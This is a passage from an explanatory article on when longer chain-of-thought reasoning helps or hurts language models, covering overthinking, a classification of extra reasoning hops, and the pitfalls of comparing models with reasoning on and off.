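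Without a thinking section, the model still wrote a step-by-step solution before its final answer, which we count as a shorter chain of thought and not a direct answer. On programming problems, removing the thinking section did not shorten the output much. These results therefore don't show that written steps are unnecessary. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller relative, probably also wrote out its steps in Ma and Hewitt's test, which would explain why it scored 65.5% on MATH with an empty thinking section and 64.9% with a full one.

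The benefit of longer thinking depends on how hard the problem is. *AdaptThink* (2025) compared answering with and without thinking on 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. Thinking helped notably only on the hard problems, and skipping it on simpler ones could improve accuracy as well as save compute. The paper then uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to think.

### When the reasoning runs too long

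More reasoning can also lower accuracy. OpenAI warns GPT-5.5 users that higher reasoning effort can lead to overthinking and worse output when instructions conflict or the model has no clear stopping point. It recommends raising effort only if tests show a measurable improvement.

Length by itself can do harm, so a longer chain's greater chance of including a wrong step can't be the only explanation for lower accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues varied the length of filler text, which contains no steps that could be wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily through 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Zheng and colleagues also found that length can do harm, by having models recite sonnets before answering.

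In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) examined errors in the content of long reasoning. They gave six reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, questions that require combining information from several documents. Each question came with the documents, so the task tested reading, not recall. They counted a hop each time a model took evidence from a new document, and compared its hops with the ones the question needed. The table lists their seven categories, which we illustrate with the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

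| Category | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Finds John Lennon, then Yoko Ono |
| Right number of hops, some wrong | Finds Paul McCartney, then one of his wives |
| Too few hops, all correct | Finds John Lennon and stops |
| Too few hops, some wrong | Finds Paul McCartney and stops |
| Extra hops after the necessary ones | Finds Yoko Ono, then reads about her exhibitions |
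| Extra hops before or among the necessary ones | Reads about the other Beatles before looking for Lennon's spouse |
| Misread question | Looks for the song's producer |

They separately marked whether the model had used all the necessary documents and whether it was overthinking, for example by checking the same relation more than twice. Removing faulty questions left 1,080 responses, all labelled by people.

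Extra hops were the most persistent error across models and datasets. Most models made exactly the right hops about 80% of the time on the simplest dataset, but the larger models did so only 45–65% of the time on MuSiQue, the hardest. Larger models made fewer errors on simple questions but still made many irrelevant hops on the harder datasets.

Correct answers mostly came from responses with exactly the right hops, but the extra hops didn't necessarily cause the wrong answers. A confusing question can make a model both search more widely and answer wrongly. DeepSeek-R1 was very accurate on MuSiQue despite often departing from the expected hops, so some of its extra hops must have been harmless, or even useful as a check. A better test would remove the irrelevant hops from a response and have the model answer again.

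### What switching reasoning off can show

Comparing one model with reasoning on and off keeps its stored knowledge the same, but the comparison isolates the effect of written steps only if the model answers directly in the "off" condition. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that reasoning models often keep reasoning when told to skip it, and *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) reports that they can recover reasoning steps after researchers suppress the thinking section. If steps appear in the "off" condition, the comparison understates their value.

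Comparing a reasoning model's scores with reasoning on and off can also overstate the benefit of reasoning. A model trained to reason may have had little practice at answering without it, so its "off" score can be lower than that of a similar model trained to answer directly. GPT-OSS-20B scored 25.9% on MATH with its reasoning section empty, about 40 points below R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has less than a tenth of the parameters. With reasoning on, it scored 16 points higher than the small model. The low score must partly reflect how GPT-OSS-20B behaves when its reasoning is disabled, so its 55-point gain is a poor estimate of what a user would gain by asking an ordinary model to reason.

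Training also improves the solutions a model writes without its thinking section. Ma and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size and design. The reasoning model did significantly better on two AIME competitions and on programming, even when it skipped the thinking section. So comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one measures the effect of all the differences in their training, including any that improve solutions written without that section.

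A fairer estimate would need two copies of the same base model, one trained to answer directly and the other to reason, with equal amounts of training on the same questions. Outsiders cannot make even the simpler comparison, with reasoning on and off, for the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject requests to set reasoning effort to "none", though OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists smaller models that still accept it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 always have reasoning available and adjust how much they use. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, Fable 5.2 still reasoned when told to answer directly.
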